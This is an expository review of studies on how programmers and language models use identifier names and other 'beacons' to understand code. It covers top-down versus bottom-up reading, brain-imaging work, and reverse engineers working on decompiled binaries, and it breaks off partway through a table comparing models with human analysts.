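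It is reasonable to use names when a task asks what a program is for, so Shen and colleagues added a test in which names should not matter. The models had to say what type of value a variable held, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding code determined the answer. Anonymous or misleading names changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, sometimes raising it, and none of the changes from the original was significant. The effect of names therefore depended on the task, and was greatest when the models had to judge a program's purpose. Novices in Teasley's experiment also lost this kind of knowledge when the names were nonsense.

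The researchers also tried to reduce this effect. Warning a model that the names might be wrong, and having it replace them with placeholders before answering, recovered only part of the lost performance on summaries. Training small models on programs with anonymous names made them more resistant to misleading names but slightly worse on ordinary code. One would expect this trade-off if names are usually informative, because a model that learns to ignore them loses useful information in every well-named program.

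One side experiment gives reason to doubt summaries as a test of understanding. The researchers put the words and symbols of programs in random order and had GPT-3.5-turbo summarize them. Its summaries scored 15.0 for overlap with a human-written summary, against 18.8 for the intact programs with their original names and only 12.8 for intact programs with misleading names. Apparently, the right words in random order helped the model produce the expected vocabulary more than working code with misleading names did.

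### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used somewhat newer and larger ones, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. In one example, they removed the meaningful names from a program that plays Minesweeper. GPT-4o had identified the game from the original code. Without the names, it described the updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game, much like the beginner with the bubble sort.

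On a larger set of such programs, GPT-4o's score for summaries fell from 87 to 59 out of 100 when the names were removed, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 88 to 77. GPT-4o also assigned the scores, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. On solutions to programming contests, GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 73 to 70. Contest programmers tend to use names like `a` and `n` anyway, and their programs often follow well-known algorithms that a model can recognize from the structure.

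Le, Pham and colleagues also asked models to predict what a program would output, which should depend only on the code. Renaming still reduced accuracy in most cases. On the contest programs, misleading names lowered the four models' accuracy by about 1 to 6 percentage points, while names made of nearly identical characters lowered it by about 8 to 24. Those nearly identical names have no false meaning, but they are presumably hard for a model to tell apart, as they would be for a person. So a drop in accuracy after renaming does not necessarily show that a model was misled by the meanings of the new names.

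It may also mean that the old names had helped the model remember an answer. To check this, the researchers changed the inputs and counted how often models still gave the original input's output. GPT-4o did so 13 times on contest programs with their original names, but only twice when the names were misleading. The familiar names seem to have helped it recall memorized answers. Textbook algorithms such as bubble sort cause the same problem in tests of people.

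The results from 2026 vary much more between models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in short Python programs with common ones drawn at random from popular projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting the output fell only from 99 to 98 percent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99 to about 76 percent. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, a small open model, fell from 68 to 61 percent.

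GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy after renaming probably doesn't show a severe dependence on names. Its accuracy fell by about as much when the researchers kept the names and rearranged the code without changing what it did, and it fell to 80 percent when they changed only the input. The names in particular were therefore not what made the original programs so easy for GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings, so the model may also have done less step-by-step reasoning than it could. Gemini 3 Pro's result is easier to interpret, and it shows that a language model need not be sensitive to renaming on this task.

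However, names matter least in tasks like predicting an output. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled wrong names while rewriting code. The model corrected the names in every test when the code was readable, but tended to keep them when it had to reconstruct readable code from a deliberately scrambled version, often next to its own comments correctly describing the operation.

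In those cases the model had evidently worked out what the code did, even though its output contained the wrong name. It may have kept the names it found because it treated them as part of the original, as a careful human restorer might. The next person to read the code would still encounter a false beacon. The study covered only two programs, and its single author both designed the tests and scored the comments, so it can't show how common this behaviour is.

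Researchers in this area have studied comments less than names. Le, Pham and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Lam and others that adds misleading comments and useless code to programs without changing their behaviour. Lam and others also found that models relied too heavily on the natural language in a program.

All of these models now have stronger successors. The evidence suggests that the weakness has shrunk or disappeared for the best models on short programs they can trace. There is much less evidence about whether the newest models are still misled by false names when they summarize or search a large body of code, where relying on names makes the most sense.

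### People and models on the same programs

Some results for people and models look similar. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, summaries worsened most when the name was the function's, less when it was a parameter's, and least when it was a local variable's. The professional developers also found parameters more useful than local variables. But the developers rated how much the names had helped them, while the models' scores measured overlapping words in a summary, so the agreement may not mean much.

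A better comparison would give both kinds of reader the same programs and the same question. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) came close to this by reusing an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of short Python or JavaScript functions, some with uninformative names and some with misleading ones. The researchers then gave the same functions to seven small language models. Five of the models never got more than about a quarter of the answers right, so we can learn little from their results about the effect of names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and the other two models.

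| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40% | 39% | 38% |
| Beginners | 34% | 27% | 26% |
| Intermediate | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Most experienced | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% |

Both models did about equally well with original and uninformative names, and lost 11 or 12 percentage points with misleading ones. The students as a whole lost only two points, but they gave too few answers to show that misleading names affect models more than people. Their percentages match 53 correct answers out of 131 with the original names and 46 out of 121 with the misleading ones. With samples this small, the study could easily have missed a real drop of ten points.

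The most surprising result is that the most experienced students did better when the names were misleading. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts rely less on names and reason about the structure of the code. That would be hard to reconcile with Wiedenbeck's finding that advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did. But these "experts" were undergraduates, and their percentages match 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones, a difference that could well be due to chance.

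The models were also tested under unusual conditions. Their scores are averages over 21 ways of asking the question, some made deliberately harder, for example by adding irrelevant code or limiting the answer to 50 tokens. The task required only an output, so neither the students nor the models had to decide what the code was for, unlike the developers who took `replaceChars` for an ordinary search-and-replace.

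## Whether programmers really read from the top down

People can use a swap or a function name as evidence without starting from a guess and working down to the code, as Brooks described. Most experiments on beacons test what people conclude when a cue is present, hidden or false, so they can't show whether the guess or the cue came first. To find that out, researchers have to observe people as they read a program, and those who have done so disagree.

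### Twelve experts and a text formatter

In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), Koenemann and Robertson asked 12 experienced programmers to change a 636-line Pascal program that formats text into pages. The program had a short main program, 39 procedures and functions, and no comments. Separate documents described each part, and six charts showed how the parts fitted together.

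The participants read a summary of the program and descriptions of four possible changes: adding boldface, altering the underlining, centring the headers and footers, and changing the default footer. Each participant then had to make one of these changes. They could see only one listing, chart or description at a time, and had to ask the experimenter for it. They thought aloud throughout and explained each request, so the researchers knew what each participant looked at, in what order, and why.

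The work took 28 minutes on average. In that time people looked at about a fifth of the procedures and functions, which contained less than a third of the code. Nobody read more than about half of the program. On average, they never came across the names of about a quarter of its parts.

The participants who had to centre the headers and footers, for example, began with the general descriptions and the main program. When they couldn't find the code that printed the footers, they guessed that it had to be somewhere under a procedure called `page`, because a footer goes at the end of a page. This led them to `putfoot`. Two of them correctly guessed, before seeing it, that there would also be a `puthead`. Both procedures called `puttl` to do the work, so a single change there could centre both headers and footers.

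This is very close to what Brooks described. The participants used their knowledge of printed pages to predict what the program had to contain, and the names served as beacons. They were good at decoding abbreviated names, although one read `leadbl` as "lead balloon" before arriving at "leading blanks".

Koenemann and Robertson conclude that experts work mainly from hypotheses. In their account, programmers read from the bottom up only when code is directly relevant to the change they are making, when they have no hypothesis, or when their hypothesis fails. Across all four tasks, the researchers found only two cases of someone intensively running the code in their head.

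However, the experiment made top-down reading easy. The participants all knew that the program formatted text and what change they had to make, so they had a primary hypothesis before they saw any code. Having to justify each request also encourages people to state a hypothesis, even if they would otherwise have browsed. Koenemann and Robertson reply that all the participants said they had worked in their normal way. But they also said that seeing one piece at a time constrained them and that switching between pieces took effort, and people will probably guess more when it is harder to look at the code.

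Reading a fifth of a program is also compatible with working either top down or bottom up. For example, a programmer can choose a single procedure because it looks relevant and then work through it line by line. Koenemann and Robertson's figures are much better evidence that programmers read selectively than that they read from the top down.

How selectively programmers read may also depend on the size of the program. Littman and colleagues had earlier found that programmers who studied a program systematically before changing it made the change more successfully. Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference between the two studies to their own program being much larger, which made reading all of it impractical. Their selective readers generally did well but missed some interactions between distant parts of the program, as Letovsky and Soloway's maintainers had. The participants would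 have noticed most of those mistakes immediately if they had been able to run the program.

### Control flow first, purpose later

In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), published as a journal article the following year, Pennington came to nearly the opposite conclusion. She tested 80 professional programmers, half working in COBOL and half in Fortran. They studied eight 15-line fragments of real programs for four and a half minutes each, and answered questions about the code between study periods.

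| Subject of the question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Single operations, such as whether a total starts at zero | 15% |
| Control flow, such as whether the program counts the last record | 21% |
| Data flow, such as whether one value affects another | 28% |
| State, or what must be true when the program reaches a certain point | 30% |
| Function, such as whether the program computes an average | 34% |

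If experts understood a program by first recognizing its purpose, one would expect them to do best on the questions about function. They did worst on those. But the questions about function may simply have been harder, so Pennington also used a memory test that avoids this problem. A shortened Python version of one of her fragments shows the idea:

```
1  clients = 0
2  total = 0
3  for order in orders:
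4      clients = clients + 1
5      total = total + order
6  average = total / clients
```

Line 2 is related to line 1 by control flow, because both run once before the loop starts, and to line 5 by purpose, because lines 2 and 5 together add up the orders. After studying a fragment, people saw single lines and had to say whether each had been in it. Seeing one line makes people quicker to recognize another that is close to it in memory, so the test can show whether line 2 is closer to line 1 or to line 5.

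People responded 105 milliseconds faster after a partner related by control flow than after one related by purpose. The difference was about 4 percent of the average response time and only just reached statistical significance. For the quarter of participants who understood the fragments best, it was 237 milliseconds. Pennington had expected purpose to come first, so the result at least doesn't reflect her own expectations.

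These fragments gave Brooks's reader very little to start from, because they came without a title, a task or the rest of the program, although some had helpful names such as `CLIENT-AVG`. Pennington's second study partly addressed this objection. Forty of the same programmers studied a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used in designing industrial plants. Its opening comments explained that the program tracked the space for wiring and the cables assigned to that space, so anyone who read them had a primary hypothesis.

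The participants had 45 minutes to study the program before they found out what they would have to change. At that point, they still answered questions about control flow best, did nearly as well on data flow, and did much worse on function. When they summarized the program, 57 percent of their statements described its procedure and only 13 percent described its function.

They then spent up to 30 minutes changing the program to produce an extra file and a list of exceptions. Afterwards, they did better on questions about data flow and function than on those about control flow. Pennington had matched the two sets of questions, so it is hard to attribute this reversal to function questions always being harder. The shift was larger among the half of the participants asked to think aloud.

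### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Koenemann and Robertson | Pennington's second study |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 636 lines, formats text | 200 lines, checks space for cables |
| When people learned what to change | Before seeing the code | After 45 minutes of study |
| Thinking aloud | Everybody | Half of the participants |
| Evidence | What people asked to see, and why | What people could answer from memory |
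| Main finding | Hypotheses about purpose guide the search | Control flow comes first, and purpose becomes clearer after the change |

The most important difference is probably the task. Someone who has to centre a footer needs to find the footer code, so searching by purpose is the obvious approach. But a programmer told to get to know a program has no reason to prefer one part to another, and following the order of execution is a sensible way to cover it all. Koenemann and Robertson also had everybody think aloud while making a change, and knowledge of purpose became prominent under the same conditions in Pennington's experiment.

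Time matters too, but can't explain the disagreement by itself. Pennington's professionals still knew more about control flow than about function after 45 minutes, while Koenemann and Robertson's experts had usually finished the whole task by then.

Familiarity may have played a part. Most programmers in 1991 had probably used a text formatter and knew what it has to do, while few would have known how engineers allocate cables in a factory. Neither experiment varied familiarity, so this is only a plausible guess.

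The two kinds of evidence also measure different things. A reader could search for code by its purpose and still remember it mainly by the order in which it runs. Both findings could then be correct, and Pennington's would be stronger evidence against Brooks's account of what readers end up knowing than against his account of how they search.

### Readers who change direction

Von Mayrhauser and Vans object to Brooks's model because it runs in one direction only, from the problem to the code. Their own "integrated metamodel" allows readers to build up three kinds of knowledge and to switch between them at any time. Take this line from a stock-keeping program:

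```
pcboards = pcboards - sold
```

A reader's program model might represent a line of code as subtracting one number from another, while the situation model represents the same line as reducing the stock of circuit boards by the number sold. Both models come from Pennington's work. A third, the top-down model, contains what the reader knows about programs of this type, for instance that stock-keeping software usually reorders goods when they run low.

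A beacon can make a reader switch from bottom-up to top-down reading. Someone reading unfamiliar code line by line may notice a swap, guess that the code sorts, and start looking for the other things a sort needs. If they find lines they can't explain, they go back to reading line by line, as the programmer who opened `sensor_median.py` did when line 6 didn't fit the hypothesis.

A model that permits any switch at any time is hard to refute. It becomes more useful if it can predict who will spend more time at which level. Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo provide some evidence on this in *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software* (1999). They recorded four professionals thinking aloud for about two hours each while tracking down real faults in systems of at least 40,000 lines. The researchers classified each of 1,485 actions, such as stating a hypothesis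 or examining a variable, by the level it concerned.

| Software | Knew this type of software | Knew this code | Domain level | Situation level | Program level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal emulator | No | Somewhat | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| Project management | Yes | No | 34% | 26% | 40% |
| Operating system | Yes | A little | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| Client and server | Yes | Well | 47% | 30% | 23% |

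All four programmers moved frequently between levels. The one who didn't know the type of software spent by far the smallest share of actions on the domain, and the one who knew both the domain and the code spent the largest. *Program Understanding Behavior During Debugging of Large Scale Software* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1997), an earlier report on the same four people, attributes the pattern to these differences in knowledge. That is plausible, but with only four people, each working on a different fault, differences between the faults could also have produced it.

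The percentages also don't measure whether programmers reasoned from the top down or the bottom up. The 1997 report calls the highest level the "top-down model", and the 1999 article calls it the "domain model". A programmer who works out from the code that a variable holds a network address has said something about the domain, but reached it from the bottom up. The frequent switching between levels is more relevant to Brooks's theory, because a single downward pass from a first guess would not produce it.

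### Whether the guess or the beacon comes first

Researchers often call two different kinds of reading "top-down". In the first, which Brooks described, a programmer expects a sort and looks for a beacon, such as a swap, to confirm the guess. In the second, the programmer comes across the swap first, guesses that the code is a sort, and then checks. O'Brien, Buckley and Shaft (2004), in *Expectation-based, inference-based, and bottom-up software comprehension*, call the first kind expectation-based and the second inference-based.

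Wyrich describes their study as an experiment with eight industrial developers. It found both kinds alongside bottom-up reading, and related them to how well participants knew the domain. *Inference-based and Expectation-based Processing in Program Comprehension*, a 2001 workshop paper by O'Brien and Buckley, gives detailed counts from a test of the same distinction, also on eight professionals.

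Four of the eight programmers worked for an insurance company and four for a healthcare company. All eight thought aloud while studying two COBOL programs, one from each company, each just over 1,200 lines long. Two people who knew COBOL then classified what the programmers had said.

They relied partly on small words. "I expect to see the bubble sort" counted as an expectation, because "the" suggests that the speaker already had a sort in mind. "I see there is a sort here" counted as an inference. If somebody described the code line by line before reaching a conclusion, that counted as bottom-up reading. Here are the totals:

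| | Expectations | Inferences | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own company's program | 20 | 31 | 20 |
| Other company's program | 2 | 36 | 4 |

All eight programmers voiced more expectations about the program from their own company, which was in a domain they knew. This fits Brooks's model, since people need some knowledge of a domain to predict what a program in it will contain. But knowing their company's coding style may have helped the programmers as much as knowing about insurance or healthcare.

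O'Brien and Buckley had predicted more bottom-up reading in the unfamiliar program, but all eight people did more of it in the familiar one. The researchers suggest that people who knew the field had time to go through the program again, line by line. If so, a good first guess may leave people more time for the details, and top-down reading doesn't simply replace bottom-up reading as they learn more about a domain.

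Most of the hypotheses in this experiment began with the code. Inferences made up 67 of the 113 episodes and expectations only 22, and inferences were more common even in the familiar program. The tally may understate expectations, because a reader who silently expects a sort and finds one may say only "there's the sort", or nothing. Still, the tally suggests that beacons prompt hypotheses at least as often as they confirm them.

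The two classifiers agreed on 108 of the 113 episodes, which O'Brien and Buckley treat as evidence that the two processes are distinct. The agreement shows that two people can apply the rules consistently, but "the" and "a" may not reliably separate two ways of thinking, since people also choose these words for grammatical reasons.

Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck found strong signs that experts read object-oriented programs, which group data with the operations on it, in a top-down, inference-driven way. This extends the evidence beyond the older languages used in the other experiments.

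### Looking for beacons in the brain

Thinking aloud may change how people read, and a memory test measures only what they remember. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) avoids both problems. The scanner records changes in blood oxygen, and researchers use these to infer which areas of the brain are more active.

In *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) scanned 11 people: five computer science students, three mathematics students and three professional programmers. Before the scan, they studied a set of short Java functions, wrote them down from memory, and studied them again. In the scanner, they saw versions of these functions and had 30 seconds to decide whether each did the same thing as one they had learned.

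Each function had four versions, combining meaningful or scrambled names with a tidy or disrupted layout. For comparison, participants also worked out what functions they had not studied, with uninformative names, would return. The researchers expected this task to force them to read from the bottom up.

Several areas of the brain were less active when people read the functions they had studied. Siegmund and colleagues take this to mean that people reached an answer more efficiently, with less mental effort. But the four versions did not differ significantly from one another. Neither scrambling the names nor disrupting the layout made a clear difference.

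The abstract nevertheless concludes that the experiment confirmed "that beacons ease comprehension". The body of the paper reports no evidence that they do. *Neural Efficiency of Top-Down Program Comprehension* (Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues, 2018), a short summary published the next year, reports no significant effect of beacons. The abstract's claim still appears in later work. Wyrich, for example, writes that beacons led to lower activity in the relevant brain areas.

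The confusion probably comes from the term "semantic cues", which the 2017 paper uses for all four versions of the functions people had studied. Half of those versions had no beacon names, and activity was just as low without the names, so the lower activity isn't evidence that they helped.

A more likely explanation is that the participants had just learned these functions and had to say only whether one was familiar and correct, whereas for the unfamiliar functions they had to work out a result. Siegmund and colleagues acknowledge that people may have recognized the functions without understanding them much. Brain activity during this task also didn't differ from activity while looking for missing semicolons and brackets, which is odd if the task required real comprehension.

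The experiment doesn't show that beacons are useless either. With 11 people, it could easily have missed a small effect. The scrambling was also incomplete. In the paper's example, `arrayAverage` became `ayyaoAwyyaky` and `counter` became `mgqakyy`, but the variables `sum` and `average` kept their names. A reader who saw `return average` at the end still had an excellent beacon. The code also kept its structural beacons, the kind Wiedenbeck studied, because it still added up numbers in a loop and divided the total by their count.

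Later brain scans haven't settled the question. Wyrich mentions work by Peitek and colleagues that combined fMRI with eye tracking and linked looking at a beacon to recalling its meaning. This is closer to what Brooks's model requires, but it doesn't show whether the reader expected the beacon. Other scans have linked reading code to brain areas involved in language, formal logic or demanding tasks in general. They help establish where in the brain the work happens, but the dispute over top-down reading is about the order of the steps.

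### Predicting readers' answers

A newer approach is to train a model to predict people's answers. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's responses in 160 psychology experiments. They gave it the tasks from nine earlier studies of code, including the 2017 scans, and measured the probability it assigned to the answers people had given.

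Centaur predicted the answers significantly better than the original Llama in seven of the nine studies. Its average error score was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama (lower is better). The improvement is small but interesting, because the psychology experiments had nothing to do with programming. Lehmen and colleagues take it as a sign that reading code draws on general habits of thought.

The result doesn't help decide between Brooks and Pennington, because Centaur predicts the answer a person gives, and a person can reach the same answer by starting from a guess or from the first line. For the scan study, Centaur also predicted people's answers nearly as well when the code was removed from its input, so its predictions there are little evidence of how people read the code.

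### Which readers and which programs

The best-supported part of Brooks's theory is that experienced programmers form hypotheses and use them to direct their search. Evidence for this comes from workplaces as well as laboratories. Wyrich describes a study by Maalej and colleagues, who observed and interviewed 28 software professionals and surveyed another 1,477. They found that developers form and test hypotheses at work, but that their experience affects where they start and the task affects their strategy.

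The claim that programmers guess a program's purpose before reading its code holds only under certain conditions. It fits experienced programmers who know what kind of program they are reading, have a particular change to make, and can find their way by informative names. Koenemann and Robertson's experts had all these advantages. Programmers who know less about the domain more often base their hypotheses on something in the code. Pennington's results suggest that readers work out the control flow first when they read short fragments without context or study a program without a particular goal.

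Brooks's strongest claim, that hypotheses drive all comprehension, doesn't fit the evidence unless every thought about a line of code counts as a hypothesis. Even Koenemann and Robertson found that experts read from the bottom up where the details mattered. The programmers O'Brien and Buckley studied did so more often in the code they knew best.

The evidence is weakest for large systems, where the detailed records come from a handful of people, and for beginners, whom most of these studies left out. A better experiment would have the same programmers read comparable programs with and without a known task, in familiar and unfamiliar fields, and record the order in which they look at the code. Each study described here either changed at most one of these conditions or changed several at once, so we can't yet say how much each contributes.

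## How reverse engineers find beacons in programs without names

The programmers Koenemann and Robertson studied found the footer code by following names like `putfoot`. Reverse engineers often have no such names. They can't get the source code, so they work out what a program does from the finished product. Some study malware, and others look for security flaws in ordinary software.

### What survives compilation

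A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, the simple operations that a processor carries out. The processor doesn't need comments, indentation or variable names, so the compiler normally leaves them out. To get some of the structure back, analysts use a decompiler, which turns the instructions into something like source code. *STRIDE* (2024) explains that the decompiler has to work out where each function begins and ends, rebuild the loops and conditions, and recover the types and names of variables.

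If somebody wrote the bubble sort in the language C and compiled it, a decompiler might show it like this:

```
void sub_401136(int *a1, int a2)
{
  for (int i = 0; i < a2; ++i)
    for (int j = 0; j < a2 - 1 - i; ++j)
      if (a1[j] > a1[j + 1]) {
        int v5 = a1[j];
        a1[j] = a1[j + 1];
        a1[j + 1] = v5;
      }
}
```

The decompiler generated the layout and all of these names. `sub_401136` comes from the function's address, and `a1` and `a2` are its first and second inputs. But the loops, the comparison and the swap are still there because the function couldn't sort without them, so an experienced reader can recognize the sort by the same beacon as before.

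The names a decompiler invents carry little information. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) gives an example from a program that sends data over a network. The source code had a variable clearly named as the length of a packet's header. The decompiler called the related variable `n`, which suggests a length but not of what, and called another variable `v29`, which suggests nothing.

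Other useful signs survive because the program needs them to run. If a program displays an error message, the message has to be somewhere in the file. A program that opens files or sends data usually calls an operating system function to do so, and often has to refer to that function by name.

Many algorithms also depend on particular numbers. MD5, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, always starts from the same four numbers, the first of which is 67452301 in base 16. An analyst who finds that number can search the web for it and quickly learn what the code probably does. The match isn't conclusive, because the related algorithm SHA-1 starts from the same four numbers plus a fifth.

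### How sixteen analysts worked

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years of experience for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020). Each chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the work on a shared screen, while an interviewer with six years in the profession asked about their decisions, hypotheses and beacons. The programs included malware, ordinary applications and the software inside devices such as routers. Three people used practice programs because their real work was confidential.

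Votipka and colleagues divide the work into three phases, starting with an overview in which analysts try to get a general picture of the program. Fifteen of the 16 analysts listed its text strings and its calls to system functions. Seven searched for signs of something they already expected, which is close to what Brooks described. Seven ran the program to see how it behaved. One of them saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version but nowhere to enter a licence code, so he guessed that the program checked the licence over the internet. He then searched the code for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the check nearby.

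In the next phase, scanning, analysts look through the promising functions without reading every line. The table shows how many analysts used each kind of beacon in this phase.

| Beacon | Analysts |
|---|---|
| Calls to system and library functions | 15 |
| Text strings | 15 |
| Patterns in the control flow | 13 |
| Constants | 11 |
| Variable names | 11 |
| The compiler's choice of instructions | 8 |
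| The function's place in the program as a whole | 6 |
| The form of a function's inputs and output | 5 |

Variable names appear in the table because some programs keep a few of them. The counts are minimums because an analyst may use a beacon without mentioning it.

Analysts often combined several beacons. One analyst, reading code from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), recognized the addresses of well-known websites and then some calls that connect to a website. He concluded that the code was checking whether the computer was online. He was probably right, but the function may also have served as a clock, because it reads the date from the website's reply and returns it only if it is later than the start of 2014. As with line 6 of the sensor program, a reader who has an explanation that seems good enough can easily assume it covers this detail too.

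Fifteen of the analysts formed hypotheses by recognizing something from earlier work. When nothing looked familiar, they used simple rules, such as starting with the largest function.

The third phase, focused experimentation, begins when an analyst has a specific question. Analysts usually stop reading at this point and run the program, as 13 of the 16 did. Most used a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows what is in its memory. One analyst suspected that a program would reach some possibly faulty code only if it received two files with a certain text in the first line. She tested this by giving it two such files. The answers lead to new questions, so analysts go back and forth between scanning and experimenting.

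Nine analysts read some code line by line, either because it was short and simple or because running the program would have been too much trouble. The software from a cheap camera, for example, wouldn't run on an ordinary computer without a lot of preparation. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

Beacons sometimes let an analyst stop reading a function early. One analyst was working through a function in a practice program that had no obvious beacons when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51. He guessed that the numbers represented a deck of cards. A variable called `hold`, a term from poker, supported the guess, so he stopped reading the function and went back to the rest of the program.

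The analysts had already solved the programs they were demonstrating, so their reasoning may have looked tidier than it was the first time. They probably left out some of their wrong guesses, although the interviewer asked for those too. The study is good evidence of the range of beacons that analysts use, but it can't show how often those beacons mislead them.

### When the author may not want to be understood

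Votipka and colleagues consider the overview unique to reverse engineering, because other programmers usually know which part of the code matters and have documents or colleagues to consult. The difference may be smaller than that, since the experts Koenemann and Robertson studied also started with a general picture. They got it from a written summary and a set of charts, whereas reverse engineers have to build it themselves.

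A more basic difference is that malware authors may prefer that nobody understands their code, whereas most programmers want their colleagues to understand theirs, or at least don't mind if they do. Malware authors sometimes plant misleading signs, so an analyst can't judge a beacon by how often it misleads people in ordinary software. The signs that are easiest to add lose the most value as evidence. Operations that the program has to perform to do its job are still fairly good evidence.

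One of the interviewed analysts thought a piece of malware used Blowfish, a published encryption algorithm, but it might have been a modified version. To check, he downloaded an ordinary implementation, compared its structure with the malware's, and had both encrypt a file of zeros. Almost any change to the algorithm would produce a different result, so comparing the outputs is a much stronger test than recognizing the algorithm by its appearance.

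### How much code experts skip

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) recorded 72 people reading two small programs in assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions, with the programs' own function names removed. The screen blurred everything except the block of instructions under the mouse, so the researchers could tell what each person looked at and for how long. They could therefore measure how much code people ignored, which an interview can't do.

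The two programs had 155 blocks, of which 94 mattered for the task. The median expert never looked at 24 blocks, while the median novice skipped only six. Of the blocks they did visit, experts dismissed an average of 22 percent in under two seconds. In one program, novices took 3.6 times as long as experts overall, but 4.8 times as long on a function that only checked whether its inputs were whole numbers. Mantovani and colleagues think experts recognized the function because such checks are common.

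However, the researchers defined an expert as anyone who finished both programs in under 172 minutes. People who skip a lot of code tend to finish sooner, so the comparison is partly circular. Experts and novices also spent almost the same share of their time, a little over 8 percent, on the irrelevant functions of the larger program. The quick dismissals are consistent with recognizing beacons, but the researchers didn't change any features of the code to find out which ones prompted the dismissals.

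### Putting names back

Since good names help people read source code, researchers have tried to restore them. *DIRE* (2019) describes a tool that learned from 164,632 compiled programs and predicted a variable's exact original name up to 74.3 percent of the time. Its successor DIRTY, from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), also suggests types. Such tools work because programmers tend to write similar code in similar situations. A suggested name is therefore a guess from the surrounding code, but it looks just like a name a programmer chose.

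Yang, Grandel and colleagues, in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), tested whether DIRTY's suggestions help. They gave 40 people with reverse engineering experience, 30 of them students, four short functions each from open-source projects and asked two questions about each function. For each function, they randomly assigned each person to see either the plain decompiler output or a version with DIRTY's names and types.

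The suggested names made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. People who had them took about 26 seconds longer per question on average, which could easily be chance. They still preferred the suggested names to the decompiler's own.

The average conceals some large effects in particular cases. One function goes through a tree, a branching arrangement of data, and applies a second function to every item. It has three inputs: the tree, the function to apply, and some extra information. DIRTY called them `t`, `e` and `cmp`, and labelled `cmp` as a function for comparing things. But the important line was essentially this:

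```
e(cmp, t)
```

This line calls `e`, so `e` must be the function and `cmp` the extra information. DIRTY had put a sensible label on the wrong input. Almost everybody who saw the plain version matched the inputs to their purposes correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. Those who got it wrong mostly said they had gone by the names and types, while those who answered correctly had looked at how the code used each input.

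On another function, people with DIRTY's suggestions took over three and a half minutes longer to answer one of the questions correctly. DIRTY had named a variable `ret`, which usually means the value a function returns, but the function never returned that variable. Across the study, people who answered incorrectly rated the suggested types as more helpful than people who answered correctly did.

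Yang and colleagues also report that people took longer when the suggested names were more similar to the originals. It would be odd if accurate names slowed people down, and with only four functions in the study, the more accurately named ones may have been harder. The small number of functions also means the study can't rule out that better names would help. But it does show that how much people like suggested names is a poor measure of the names' value. This matters for studies like *ALT4Decompile* (2025), in which 12 people compared the output of several decompilers. Beginners liked the new tool's output most and professionals gave it lower ratings, but the study didn't test what either group had understood.

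### Analysts with a language model at hand

Language models can explain a function in words as well as name its variables. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices as they studied two practice programs without being able to run them. One was a server with its own communication protocol, and the other managed encrypted files. For one of the programs, each person could ask a language model, usually a 2024 model such as GPT-4o, to summarize functions, suggest names or look for security flaws. Participants then explained in writing how to get at a protected file, and the researchers scored each explanation out of eight.

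With the model, novices earned about 98 percent more points per minute, while the experts' slight improvement was not statistically significant. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because Basque and colleagues give two figures for novices without a model, 0.04 and 0.06 points per minute. Novices with a model earned 0.07, so the gain is much smaller if the second figure is correct. The researchers also conclude that novices with a model matched the experts, but they base this on finding no significant difference, and a real gap could go undetected in a study of this size.

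The model was best at recognizing standard algorithms. It gave suitable names to 85 percent of the functions that implemented one, compared with 66 percent for people. On the other functions, its names were suitable 57 percent of the time and people's 65 percent, a difference that was not significant. This is what we'd expect if the model, like a human expert, relies on features it has seen many times.

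People who named more things themselves tended to understand the programs better, but there was no such link for names that the model added. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a hypothesis, and that the model's names let people skip this step. Understanding may instead come first, since a function is easier to name once someone understands it. Still, nine of the ten most successful participants usually asked the model all their questions about a function during their first visit to it.

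A model's output can also mislead analysts. Because of it, three participants reported a security flaw that didn't exist, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. Overall, though, using a model didn't make mistakes more common. Of the 96 written explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, and 10 of those came from people working without a model.

### Models working alone

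In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine newer models, which used the decompiler on their own. Each model tried each program five times. The table compares the scores, out of seven, of the three best models and the ten people who earned the most points per minute on each program.

| | Server | File manager |
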